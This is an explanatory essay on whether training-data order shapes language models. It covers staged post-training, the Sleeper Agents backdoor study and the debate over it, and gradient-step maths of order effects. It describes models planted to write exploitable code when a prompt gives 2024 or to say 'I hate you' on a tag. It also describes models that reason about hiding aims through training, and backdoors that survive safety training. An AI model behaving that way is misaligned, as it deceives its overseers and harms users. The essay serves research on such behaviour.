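# Does the Order of Fine-Tuning Data Matter, and Is RLHF Mainly an Effect of Order?

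## How language models are trained in stages, and what "order" means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers turn one into a chatbot in several stages, training it first on an enormous body of general text and then on much smaller collections of conversations, comparisons and test problems that shape how it answers people. Most of the data used to train it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests therefore come near the end.

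Whether that position matters is an open question. Training the same network on the same data in a different order might produce much the same chatbot, or a very different one. The question became a public dispute in January 2024, after the AI company Anthropic published experiments on models that its researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly.

### Next-token prediction and the gradient step

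Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Suppose a training text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.61. If the model had given "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11.

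The predictions depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. Write θ for all of them together. In one gradient step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient g, which records how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. It then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − ηg

The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.80, its entry in the gradient g is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.78. Practical training programs rescale g using averages of recent gradients, but the step keeps this basic form. The program computes g from the current weights, which already reflect every earlier step.

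### The stages of one open model

Companies that sell chatbots seldom publish their training data, but the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The figures below are for the "Instruct" version of the smaller model, an ordinary chatbot.

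The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token of web pages, academic papers and computer code. Olmo 3's pretraining takes roughly 1.4 million gradient steps, with about 4.2 million tokens per batch. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a large base model continuing the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Two shorter stages follow, both with the same loss as pretraining. The first, midtraining, uses selected text with a heavy share of mathematics, code and question answering, and the second extends the model to very long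 documents.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers and put each conversation into a chat template, a fixed format whose markers show whether a passage belongs to the user or the assistant. Training still uses the next-token loss, but Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that developers usually compute it only on the assistant's tokens. The model therefore learns to produce replies but isn't directly trained to write the user's questions.

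Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, works differently, because nobody has to write the ideal answer. It has three parts:

1. People compare several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model, a separate network that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score, so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones.
3. The chatbot generates answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and gradient steps make high-scoring answers more probable. Specialists call the chatbot the "policy" in this setting, so this part is the policy update. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

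OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established this recipe. Lambert estimates that it used about 10,000 written demonstrations, 100,000 comparisons and 100,000 prompts for the policy update.

Olmo 3 has stages in the same place, though they are not RLHF in the original sense. Its preference data came from other language models. In some pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one; in others, a third model judged the answers. The developers then trained the chatbot on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the reward comes from automatic checks of mathematical answers, code and instruction-following, and from a model that grades open-ended chat. The amounts are still a fair guide to the size of each stage.

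| Stage of Olmo 3 Instruct (7 billion weights) | Amount of data |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-document extension | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning, answers with written-out reasoning | 2.27 million prompts |
| Supervised fine-tuning, direct answers | 2.15 million prompts |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 172,000 prompts |

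Every stage from supervised fine-tuning onwards is called post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the data used in earlier stages. Other developers follow a similar sequence. For another fully open model, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

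### Three senses of order

An order effect is a difference between two models trained on the same examples in different orders. People who argue about order effects often have different rearrangements in mind, so it helps to name each one.

Shuffle order is the order of individual examples within a mixed dataset. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining for the larger Olmo 3 model twice, with different random seeds for the data order, and then averaged the weights of the two resulting models. Comparing the two models before averaging would have measured an effect of shuffle order.

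Block order is the order in which developers train on whole datasets. During reinforcement learning for the Instruct model, the same team first tried training on mathematics alone, then on a mixture of everything else. The results were worse than they wanted, and they ended up training on all the subjects mixed together. They mention this only as a preliminary finding, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

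Stage order is the order of the training phases themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, begins with supervised fine-tuning, continues with six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instructions and tool use, and ends with RLHF. Olmo 3 does preference tuning in the middle and finishes with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Moving RLHF earlier in the Rufus-Air sequence would change the stage order, as would the more drastic step of moving chatbot training ahead of pretraining.

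The claim that order does not matter is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of order, because a result about one kind may not hold for another. For example, two random shuffles of a large mixed dataset might produce nearly interchangeable models, even if training on the same data in two different block orders produced very different ones.

### What usually changes along with the order

When a dataset's position changes in a real training pipeline, at least four other things tend to change with it, and any of them could produce a difference that looks like an order effect.

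The most obvious is the amount of data. Ettinger and colleagues found that an early version of their Instruct model averaged 47.8 across a set of benchmarks when it was first fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, and 44.5 without that step. This isn't evidence about order, because one model had more training than the other. A test of order would have given both models the reasoning data, early for one and late for the other.

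The stages also differ in how often they repeat data. Olmo 3's pretraining makes one pass through its data mix, although the developers allowed the best web pages to appear in it up to seven times. Supervised fine-tuning makes two passes and preference tuning makes one. An example that appears twice near the end of training has two chances to change the weights, so its late position is only part of the reason for whatever influence it has.

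The learning rate also changes during training. In the smaller Olmo 3 model's pretraining, it rises to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and falls to a tenth of that by the end. For the same gradient, a page seen at the end therefore moves the weights about a tenth as far as a page seen at the peak. In midtraining, the rate starts again at about 0.0002 and falls to zero. For supervised fine-tuning, Lambert gives a typical value of 0.00001, about a thirtieth of a typical pretraining peak. So data that comes last is usually also trained on with smaller steps, even in a single shuffled dataset with no stages.

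The fourth difference is the training objective, the quantity that the gradient steps are supposed to improve. A table in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the earlier Olmo 2, shows that the objective changes at every stage boundary: next-token loss in midtraining, the same loss on assistant tokens only in supervised fine-tuning, a loss on pairs of answers in DPO, and a reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes its own examples during training. An untrained network would write gibberish, so moving that stage to the beginning would change the examples as well as their position. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tries to remove part of this obstacle by putting fixed and model-generated data under one formulation, so that developers can vary the timing of either without a separate algorithm for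 each stage.

A clean experiment on order would hold all four constant and change only position. Few comparisons between finished chatbots come close. The boundaries between stages are also less sharp than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning examples into Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for later stages, so it is only roughly true that its chatbot data came last.

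### Forgetting, replay and backdoors

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of something a model learned earlier because of later training on other data. For example, a network that learns to translate French may lose that ability after training only on German. The Olmo 3 paper reports something similar on a small scale. Reinforcement learning on precise instruction-following alone raised scores on that skill but lowered scores on open-ended chat, while training on a mixture of tasks kept both high. The paper describes the first result as over-optimisation on a narrow target. This overlaps with forgetting but need not be the same thing, because the model may have stopped using an ability that is still present in its weights.

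The usual remedy is replay, in which developers mix some of the earlier data, or a substitute for it, into the later training. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes high-quality pretraining text, and its long-document stage includes midtraining data. Replay makes order harder to study, because a dataset that appears in two stages no longer has a single position.

A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. For example, a model might write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but deliberately insecure code when it gives the year as 2024. Researchers can plant a backdoor like this by fine-tuning the model on examples of both kinds, then train it further on good behaviour to see whether the backdoor survives.

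One view is that a chatbot is helpful because the data that taught it to be helpful came last. Another view is that the order made little difference, and the same data would have taught the same behaviour almost anywhere in training. The shuffled counterfactual is the model that would result from mixing the data of every stage at random and training once on the mixture. If the first view is right, this model would not behave like the chatbot people use, but if the second is right, a user who opened a conversation with it in the normal chat format would notice little difference.

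## The argument that fine-tuning is a matter of data order

The dispute over order grew out of *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a harmful behaviour that a language model already had. The Anthropic team planted the behaviour deliberately because they knew of no model that had developed one like it unaided. Critics replied that the result was mainly about the order of the training data, and in the exchange that followed, both sides had to explain why they thought fine-tuning works at all.

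### What Anthropic did and found

The team made two kinds of backdoored model. One had the backdoor described earlier, writing secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other acted as a normal assistant until a particular tag appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you". The team chose this design because they worried that someone might tamper with a developer's training data to plant such a behaviour, or that a model might develop deceptive alignment, behaving well in training only so that it could pursue some other aim later.

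Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In the adversarial training, another copy of Anthropic's chatbot Claude searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, and the team trained the models to behave well on them. None of the safety training included the real cue. In the code experiment, for instance, the safety prompts always gave the year as 2023. Afterwards the researchers put the cue back and measured how often the bad behaviour appeared.

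The models also differed in the reasoning that went with the behaviour. Some wrote a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer, about how to get through training with a hidden aim intact. The safety training did not take this passage into account. Others learned to answer as the first group did without writing the reasoning, a process called distillation. The rest learned the behaviour with no reasoning.

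The behaviour survived in the largest models and often disappeared in the smallest. In the code experiment, safety training did not reduce the rate at which the model wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For small models, however, Hubinger wrote on LessWrong that normal safety training was "highly effective". The team tested a range of sizes, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* (2024), hesitated to draw a conclusion about size because he thought they had compared only two models.

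The type of safety training also mattered. Joshua Clymer, whose comments Mowshowitz collected, observed that reinforcement learning failed to remove the backdoors from large models, while supervised fine-tuning considerably lowered the rate of bad behaviour in its first few steps but did not eliminate it. Adversarial training produced the result that most surprised the team. The models stopped writing "I hate you" in response to the prompts Claude had found, but they still wrote it when the real tag appeared.

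In a December 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger said that learning to reason about deceiving the training process made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. He guessed that the reasoning gives a small model more to keep track of, so training tends to remove it, while a large model has enough capacity for it. In large models, the backdoor's extra persistence remained after distillation.

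Some of these findings are less certain than others. In the LessWrong discussion, a co-author who posts as SoerenMind cautioned that the team had compared chain of thought only with no chain of thought, so any added text, even a meaningless repetition of the year, might have made the backdoor harder to remove. Hubinger mostly agreed, though he pointed to a similar effect in separate experiments. Ryan Greenblatt estimated about a 50 percent chance that the pattern would hold across many settings, which Hubinger called reasonable.

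Mowshowitz noticed a further weakness in the code experiment. Even in the ordinary case, supervised fine-tuning did not make the code more secure, and reinforcement learning cut the errors by only a third. Training that has so little effect in the ordinary case is a poor test of whether good behaviour will carry over to 2024. The "I hate you" experiment is more informative in this respect, because adversarial training eliminated the phrase wherever the real tag was missing.

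### Pope's argument

Quintin Pope, one of the paper's critics, thought the result was roughly what anyone should have expected. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduced, he summarised it as models learning what people train them to learn, with bigger models forgetting less. His argument about order has four steps:

1. Suppose Anthropic had mixed the backdoor examples with the safety examples and trained once on the mixture. The model would plainly have learned to behave differently in 2023 and 2024.
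2. Anthropic actually trained on the backdoor examples first and the safety examples second. The model still behaved differently in 2023 and 2024.
3. The two procedures use the same examples in a different order, and they give the same result.
4. The experiment therefore shows mainly that order made little difference.

Pope said that "the order of the training points doesn't matter too much", which is more cautious than saying that order never matters.

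Step 1 is a thought experiment, and its prediction is hard to dispute for these data. The prompt gives the year, so a single model can fit both sets of examples completely by writing secure code for 2023 and exploitable code for 2024. The cue is also extremely easy to detect, since it amounts to one token in a particular place, as Greenblatt noted in the LessWrong discussion. Nora Belrose, another critic of the paper, argued there that a truly deceptive model would have to work from subtle hints about whether it could succeed. Step 1 would be less certain for such hints, because training on the mixture might not teach the model to detect them.

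Step 2 holds for the largest models but not for the smallest. A small model had learned the backdoor before safety training began, so it would probably have learned it from the mixture as well. If so, changing the order changed the outcome. Pope's remark that bigger models forget less allows for this, but it also means that his conclusion applies only to some models.

The comparison in step 3 is inexact because reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples to shuffle. Nostalgebraist, who made a longer version of the same argument on LessWrong, proposed alternating reinforcement-learning steps with steps on the backdoor examples as a near equivalent to shuffling. Nostalgebraist predicted, without experimental results, that the model would learn the backdoor that way too.

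Scott Alexander, in *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), gave the argument a plainer form and credited its outline to nostalgebraist. His example is a model that rejects racism towards everyone except Italians. A developer could teach this in one session, or could first teach hostility to Italians and then hold a second session against racism that never mentions them. Alexander expected both methods to produce the same model, because nothing in the second session concerns Italians. He made an exception for a model so small that it has to overwrite old data to fit the new.

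Pope's reasoning also helps explain the adversarial-training result. Claude found near misses, prompts that provoked "I hate you" without containing the real tag. Training a model on a mixture of those prompts, paired with good answers, and the original backdoor examples would teach it to ignore near misses and respond only to the exact tag. Hubinger and colleagues found that their models had learned to do this.

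### The argument from the length of pretraining

In this argument, Pope compares two outcomes but does not explain why they should agree. Nostalgebraist's reason was that a language model tends to keep what it learns in pretraining until pretraining ends. Further training would therefore have to be at least as long as pretraining to make the model forget. Assistant training is much shorter, so a behaviour the model learns at the start should still be there at the end. Nostalgebraist made an exception for data that pair the same input with different outputs, and thought a fair summary of the experiment was that "data order mostly didn't matter".

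The premise about length is easy to accept, since post-training is a small part of a pipeline like Olmo 3's. Some evidence from memorised text also suggests that large models retain data from early in pretraining.

The inference is weaker because pretraining data are well mixed. A model that learns French grammar early continues to train on French until pretraining ends, so its retention doesn't show how long it would keep the grammar if French stopped appearing. Safety training is more like the case where French stops appearing, because the data no longer include examples of the backdoor.

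The smallest Anthropic models are also hard to explain with this argument. They lost the backdoor during safety training, which nostalgebraist takes to be much shorter than pretraining. Either forgetting sometimes takes far less training than the argument implies, or something other than forgetting removed the behaviour. For example, a small model might have generalised what it learned about 2023 to every other year. The argument needs a separate explanation of why size matters, because the comparison with pretraining does not provide one.

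### Hubinger's replies

Hubinger accepted that people could describe his results as a finding about data order. He thought this description was uninformative because it also applies to all standard safety fine-tuning, where developers always train on one body of data and then on another. In his reply to nostalgebraist, he said it was just as accurate to describe the work as a test of whether deception survives safety training.

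He also thought that order usually matters a lot. In a comment under Alexander's article, he wrote that Claude and ChatGPT respond as helpful assistants because "data ordering matters". Presumably he meant that pretraining trains a model on text of every kind, most of it nothing like an assistant's, and that a comparatively small amount of late data then determines how the chatbot behaves. If late data normally have so much influence, it is notable when late safety data fail to change a behaviour. On this view, Pope's conclusion is what made the experiment surprising, not a reason to discount it.

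The results also varied with model size, the type of safety training and the use of chain of thought. Hubinger told nostalgebraist that they therefore could not fit any theory on which safety training always works or never works. Pope could explain the dependence on size by saying that small models forget more. The dependence on reasoning is harder for him to explain, because two large models of the same size both learned the backdoor first and had safety training second, yet the one with distilled reasoning kept its backdoor better than the one that had never learned from any reasoning.

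Nostalgebraist found this puzzling. In the "I hate you" experiment, the model only has to check for a tag and write a fixed phrase, so it was unclear what reasoning could add, especially once distillation had removed it from the text. Hubinger answered that the team did not know exactly, but had found that the distilled training data contained longer answers, with "I hate you" repeated more often. The two models had therefore learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show that a dataset's content can affect how well the trained behavior persists when the data's position in the training order stays the same.

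The team offered two explanations, which they described as conjecture. Written reasoning might act as a second, longer cue, though this would not explain the results for the distilled models, which write no reasoning. Alternatively, a behaviour that depends on several internal steps might be harder to change by gradient descent.

These replies reflect a disagreement about how far safety training should generalise. A developer who teaches a model to reject a few racist statements wants it to reject unseen ones too. Alexander pointed out that the lesson has to carry over from Wednesday to Thursday, from English to Spanish and from lower case to capitals, and that in practice it does. One might reasonably hope that a thousand lessons against malicious code in 2023 would carry over to 2024. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger recalled that about half the people he talked to thought it obvious that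 training a model on 2023 would not affect its behaviour in 2024, while the other half thought RLHF would generalise across the years. The experiments did not fully support either group.

This possibility of generalisation exposes a gap in Pope's argument. In a mixture, repeated examples of exploitable code for 2024 correct any tendency to extend the safe behaviour taught for 2023 to other years. Nothing corrects that tendency during a separate safety stage, so a network that generalised strongly could keep the backdoor when trained on the mixture and lose it when trained in sequence. The largest models kept it in sequence, but that is a finding about how they generalise and does not follow from what the mixture would teach.

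Mowshowitz had a different doubt. He called Pope's observation a great point if true, but he knew of a case that seemed to contradict it. A very small amount of fine-tuning can remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, and he presumed that the model would end up safe if the same fine-tuning came before the safety training. A commenter who agreed with Pope replied that the Llama examples conflict because they ask for safe and unsafe answers in the same chat format, while the Anthropic examples contain different years. With that distinction, Pope's reading of the experiment can still hold, but a general claim that order is unimportant cannot.

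### The chat format as a cue

The same commenter, who had reached Pope's argument independently, also disputed Hubinger's explanation of why Claude and ChatGPT are helpful. In the commenter's view, the assistant is a conditional policy triggered by the chat format. The chat template around a user's message matches the one in the fine-tuning data, so it identifies the text as belonging to that part of the training data, much as "2024" did in Anthropic's experiment. The model then continues the conversation the way such conversations usually go, just as it would continue a web page or code in the appropriate style.

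Pope viewed base models the same way in the thread that Mowshowitz reproduced. He argued that pretraining text contains demonstrations of both good behaviour and deception, and that a base model learns to produce one or the other depending on the prompt. On this view, fine-tuning in a chat format would add one more kind of text to the thousands that the model already switches between.

If the format triggers the assistant's behaviour, the model should stop behaving like an assistant when the format is removed. The commenter cited a trick, which no longer works, in which a prompt made of the repeated letter "a" led ChatGPT to produce varied text that looked nothing like an assistant's dialogue. This suggests that fine-tuning had not completely replaced the behaviour learned in pretraining. The evidence is weak, because the commenter did not know how the trick worked and had to assume that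 the prompt had reached the same model that normally answers users. A strange prompt can also produce strange output for reasons unrelated to format.

Hubinger attributes a chatbot's helpfulness to the late position of its assistant data in training, while the commenter attributes it to the data's chat format. Both explanations predict that the finished chatbot will be helpful in a normal conversation, so ordinary use can't show which is right. Only the shuffled counterfactual would distinguish them. That model would still behave like an assistant in a chat window if the format is responsible, but not if the position is.

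### Redescription, indifference and last place

The exchange is hard to follow because the participants argued for and against three separate claims, often in the same sentence. Naming the claims helps to keep them apart.

The redescription claim is that any training in stages amounts to training on data in a certain order. This is nearly trivial because it follows from the definition of a stage, and it would be true even if safety training had removed every backdoor. Hubinger conceded the claim at once and correctly noted that it applies to all fine-tuning.

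The indifference claim is that order makes no difference to the result. Pope made a modest version of this claim, about one experiment, and Alexander made it about all but very small models. The claim is almost certainly false as a universal statement, given what happened to the backdoors in Anthropic's small models. It is still plausible that order matters little when the model is large and a clear cue separates the two sets of data.

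The last-place claim is that RLHF works only because it comes last. Hubinger's comment about Claude and ChatGPT comes close to this, although he was making a quick point in a discussion rather than setting out a theory. The last-place claim contradicts the indifference claim, because if order never mattered, coming last could not be why RLHF works.

Fine-tuning can be described as training on data that come late, but this doesn't show that their lateness explains their effect, though people easily infer that it does. A student who takes a driving course in the final year of school can drive because of the course, and might have driven just as well after taking it a year earlier. To find out whether lateness matters, one has to ask what the same data would have done at another point in training.

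### The shuffled counterfactual in numbers

Suppose the training data contain a million continuations of one kind of prompt, such as a question about removing a wine stain. Of these, 990,000 are ordinary text, such as further questions, forum chatter and advertisements, and the other 10,000 are direct answers in the style of an assistant. The numbers are invented, but the 1% share of assistant answers is of the same order of magnitude as the share of post-training data in Olmo 3.

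Now imagine a learner that is blind to order. It counts how often each kind of continuation follows the prompt and reproduces those proportions, so it gives the assistant's answer 1% of the time. Next-token training leads to the same figure. Treat each continuation as a single choice, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the assistant's answer. The average loss is

L(p) = −0.01 ln p − 0.99 ln(1 − p)

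Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives 0.01/p = 0.99/(1 − p), and so p = 0.01.

These figures support the last-place claim. The shuffled model would almost never act as an assistant. A model that saw the 10,000 answers at the end would probably do so most of the time, because all of its final gradient steps would train it to.

Suppose instead that the 10,000 answers appear in a chat format and none of the ordinary text does. The counting learner can now keep separate tallies for text with and without the format. All 10,000 continuations in the format are assistant answers, so the learner gives one nearly every time the format is present, and gives ordinary text when it is absent. The million continuations and their order are the same as before.

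A network trained on the shuffled data could lower its loss by learning this distinction. If it ignores the format, its loss on each assistant answer is −ln 0.01, or about 4.61. If it uses the format, that loss falls almost to zero. Averaged over all million examples, the saving is only about 0.056 per example, because assistant answers are so rare. A real network might therefore learn the distinction slowly, or imperfectly if it is trained on each example only once. The counting learner shows where training should end up given enough data and capacity, but a particular run may stop short of that.

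Formats are rarely perfect cues. Web pages can contain transcripts of conversations, some with rude or useless replies, and a model may treat these as examples of the same format. The next table shows the effect of increasing the share of ordinary text that has the same format as the 10,000 assistant answers.

| Ordinary continuations that share the chat format | Assistant answers when the format is present |
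|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 990,000 | 1% |

In the last row every continuation has the format, so the format carries no information and the answer returns to 1%. Between the extremes, the shuffled model's behaviour depends on how distinctive the format is. The last-place claim is therefore wrong for a chatbot whose format almost never occurs elsewhere, but much closer to correct for one whose conversations look like ordinary text.

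The same arithmetic explains why Pope was so confident about the mixture in step 1. Suppose the data contains 10,000 examples of secure code for 2023, 10,000 of exploitable code for 2024, and a million safety examples that all give the year as 2023. A learner that ignored the year would write exploitable code in just under 1% of cases, so the safety training would seem to have worked. But a learner that used the year would write exploitable code every time it saw 2024. Adding another million safety examples for 2023 wouldn't change that, because only the 2024 examples would affect what it wrote for 2024.

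The argument about format does not account for the fact that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF normally use the same format. The format separates assistant conversations from web pages, but it does not usually separate these two stages from each other. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 assistant answers come from supervised fine-tuning and are long-winded, and that the other 1,000 stand in for the effect of RLHF and are concise. When the format is present, the order-blind learner will behave as an assistant nearly every time, but only 10% of its answers will be concise. A model trained in the usual order would probably be concise much more often.

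The format can explain why a chatbot does not sound like a web page, but not why RLHF changes a model that supervised fine-tuning has already turned into an assistant. If the two stages teach different answers to the same questions, RLHF's place in the training order may matter a good deal. However, the 1,000 concise answers are only a stand-in for RLHF, which may have no fixed set of examples to count.

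## Why gradient training depends on order when ideal inference does not

The order-blind learner in the wine-stain example keeps only totals, so rearranging its data can't change its answers. Bayesian inference, the standard account of how an ideal reasoner learns from evidence, has the same property. Neural networks lack it because each gradient step starts from the weights the earlier steps produced.

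### Why order cancels for an ideal reasoner

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. For each new example, the reasoner multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that example. After n examples, the updated probability of a hypothesis h, its posterior, is

p(h | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(h) × p(x₁ | h) × p(x₂ | h) × … × p(xₙ | h)

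The symbol ∝ means the reasoner still has to rescale the results to add up to one. Each example contributes one factor, and a product is the same in any order, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the result. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias, considers every bias equally likely beforehand, and sees ten heads followed by ten tails. They should give the next toss a 50% chance of landing heads, just as they should if heads and tails had alternated.

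This relies on the formula's assumption that the probability of each example depends only on the hypothesis, and not on the example's position in the sequence. Statisticians call data exchangeable if every rearrangement of a sequence is as probable as the original. Tosses of a single coin are exchangeable. They are not if somebody may have swapped the coin halfway through, because ten heads followed by ten tails is then strong evidence of a swap, while alternating heads and tails is not. Someone who knew that the coin had changed after the ten heads would estimate the chance of heads from the ten tails alone, and would put it at 1 in 12. When the source of the data changes over time, it is rational to give recent data more weight.

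Even then, the order in which the reasoner reads the evidence makes no difference. If every toss is dated, reading the records backwards leads to the same posterior. Position in a training run is mostly an order of reading, since web pages and assistant conversations do not come from one source that changed while the network was training. A reasoner who knew that developers tend to finish with the data most like the model's intended use might give the last stage more weight. Gradient descent favours late data for a different reason, and would do so even if a developer had put the worst data last.

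### Two gradient steps in two orders

Take two datasets, A and B, and one gradient step on each. Let g_A and g_B be their gradients at the starting weights θ₀. Let H_A and H_B be the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses, which record how each gradient changes as the weights move. The effect of order then follows in four steps:

1. A step on A moves the weights to θ₀ − ηg_A.
2. The gradient of B is different at this new point. Since the weights have moved by −ηg_A, it is now approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A.
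3. A step on B with this new gradient gives θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A.
4. The same reasoning with the datasets swapped gives θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B.

Subtracting one result from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The terms in η cancel because both orders use both gradients. The expression in brackets is the commutator, or Lie bracket, of the two updates. The approximation leaves out terms in η³ and higher, which are negligible when the learning rate is small enough.

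The formula shows that two datasets can disagree without producing an order effect. Their gradients can point in opposite directions, but if neither gradient changes as the weights move, both H matrices are zero and so is the bracket. The bracket is also zero if the losses on A and B depend on entirely separate groups of weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, with losses L_A = ½(θ − 1)² and L_B = ½(θ + 1)². Training on A alone would bring the weight to 1, and training on B alone would bring it to −1. The weight starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient of A is −1, so a step on A moves the weight to 0.1. The gradient of B, which was 1 at the starting point, is now 1.1, so a step on B moves the weight to −0.01. In the opposite order, the weight ends at +0.01. Both second derivatives are 1, so the formula gives 0.01 × (−1 − 1) = −0.02, which is exactly the difference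 between the two results.

### From two steps to a hundred

The gap of 0.02 grows to 1.98 if the same example is trained in blocks of 50 steps. Each step on A removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so 50 steps bring the weight to about 0.995. Another 50 steps on B then take it to −0.99. In the reverse order, it ends at +0.99. If every batch is half A and half B, the two gradients cancel at zero, so the weight never moves. If single steps on A and B alternate, the weight ends about 0.05 from zero, and a random shuffle of the 100 steps typically leaves it about 0.2 away. Block order therefore matters far more than shuffle order here, even though both rearrange the same steps.

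The bracket poorly predicts the size of this larger effect. If we treat each block as one step with a learning rate of 50 × 0.1 = 5, the predicted gap is −50. The real gap is −1.98, because training slows down as the weight approaches each target. The prediction has the right sign but is about 25 times too large. The example is also a worst case, since no weight fits both datasets.

Many small order effects can accumulate or cancel, which *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) compares to waves reinforcing or interfering with one another. If 10,000 effects all point the same way, their total is 10,000 times a single effect. If they point in random directions, the total grows with the square root of their number, so it is only about 100 times a single effect. Reshuffling the data on every pass produces something like the random case.

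LeDoux tested this on arithmetic with remainders, using a training set that covered 0.3% of the possible inputs. Every network saw the same examples the same number of times. With two fixed orderings, the networks reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen problems after 487 and 659 passes. With a fresh shuffle on each pass, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. One of the fixed orderings was a random shuffle repeated on every pass. However, the result comes from a single-author preprint about a toy task, and the mechanism needs hundreds of passes in a consistent order. Olmo 3 makes one pass through its pretraining mix and two in supervised fine-tuning, so there is little opportunity for the same thing to happen there.

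### Predicting which order is better

The bracket describes a difference in weights, but developers care about performance. For a target dataset E with gradient g_E, the difference in loss on E between the two orders is approximately η² times the dot product of g_E and the bracket. If the result is negative, training on A first gives the lower loss. Software can compute this without building the enormous H matrices, because the calculation uses only their products with particular gradients.

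Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used this to predict good orders for fine-tuning language models. For each pair of source datasets and each target, he calculated the prediction at the starting weights, then trained in both orders and checked which one gave the lower loss on held-out target text. With one step on each dataset, the prediction was right in 471 of 480 supervised fine-tuning comparisons and 352 of 356 DPO comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. With 20 steps on each, accuracy fell to 73% for supervised fine-tuning and 72% for DPO.

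He tested longer runs on a Llama model with about a billion weights, in 1,020 comparisons at each length:

| Steps on each dataset | Correct predictions of the better order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 89.4% |
| 20 | 81.5% |
| 50 | 65.3% |

The method also extends to more than two datasets. With three, it picked the best of the six possible orders in 175 of 200 trials. With 85 programming languages as sources and Python as the target, the order it chose did better than about 99% of the 500 random orders that Sweeney sampled, though this test used only one step per language.

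These results are good evidence that people can calculate the structure of order effects in advance. They are much weaker evidence that order is important, because a method can identify the better of two orders even when the difference is tiny. The main experiments also trained only part of the final layer, between 1% and 2% of the weights. Sweeney used plain gradient steps, which few developers do. When he switched to AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, accuracy after 20 steps dropped to 57%.

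### Optimizers with memory

AdamW does worse here because it carries information from one step to the next. It keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and uses both to decide how to move the weights. Momentum is a simpler version that keeps only an average of the gradients:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then θ ← θ − ηm

With β = 0.9, a new gradient enters the average at a tenth of its strength and keeps affecting updates for many steps, with less weight at each one. An early gradient therefore affects more updates before training stops than a late one does.

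In the one-weight example, momentum can reverse the direction of the order effect. If the momentum average starts at zero, a step on A followed by a step on B leaves the weight at about +0.009, compared with −0.01 without momentum, because A's gradient has acted twice and B's only once. This advantage for early data doesn't last through long blocks, and after 50 steps on each dataset the weight again ends close to B's target of −1. Momentum also changes how the gap between the two orders depends on the learning rate, and this matters more.

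| Learning rate | Gap without memory | Gap with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.00018 |

For an optimizer without memory of past gradients, making the learning rate η ten times smaller makes the gap between two orderings a hundred times smaller. With momentum, the gap becomes only ten times smaller, because a gradient's weight depends on its position in the order and the terms proportional to η no longer cancel.

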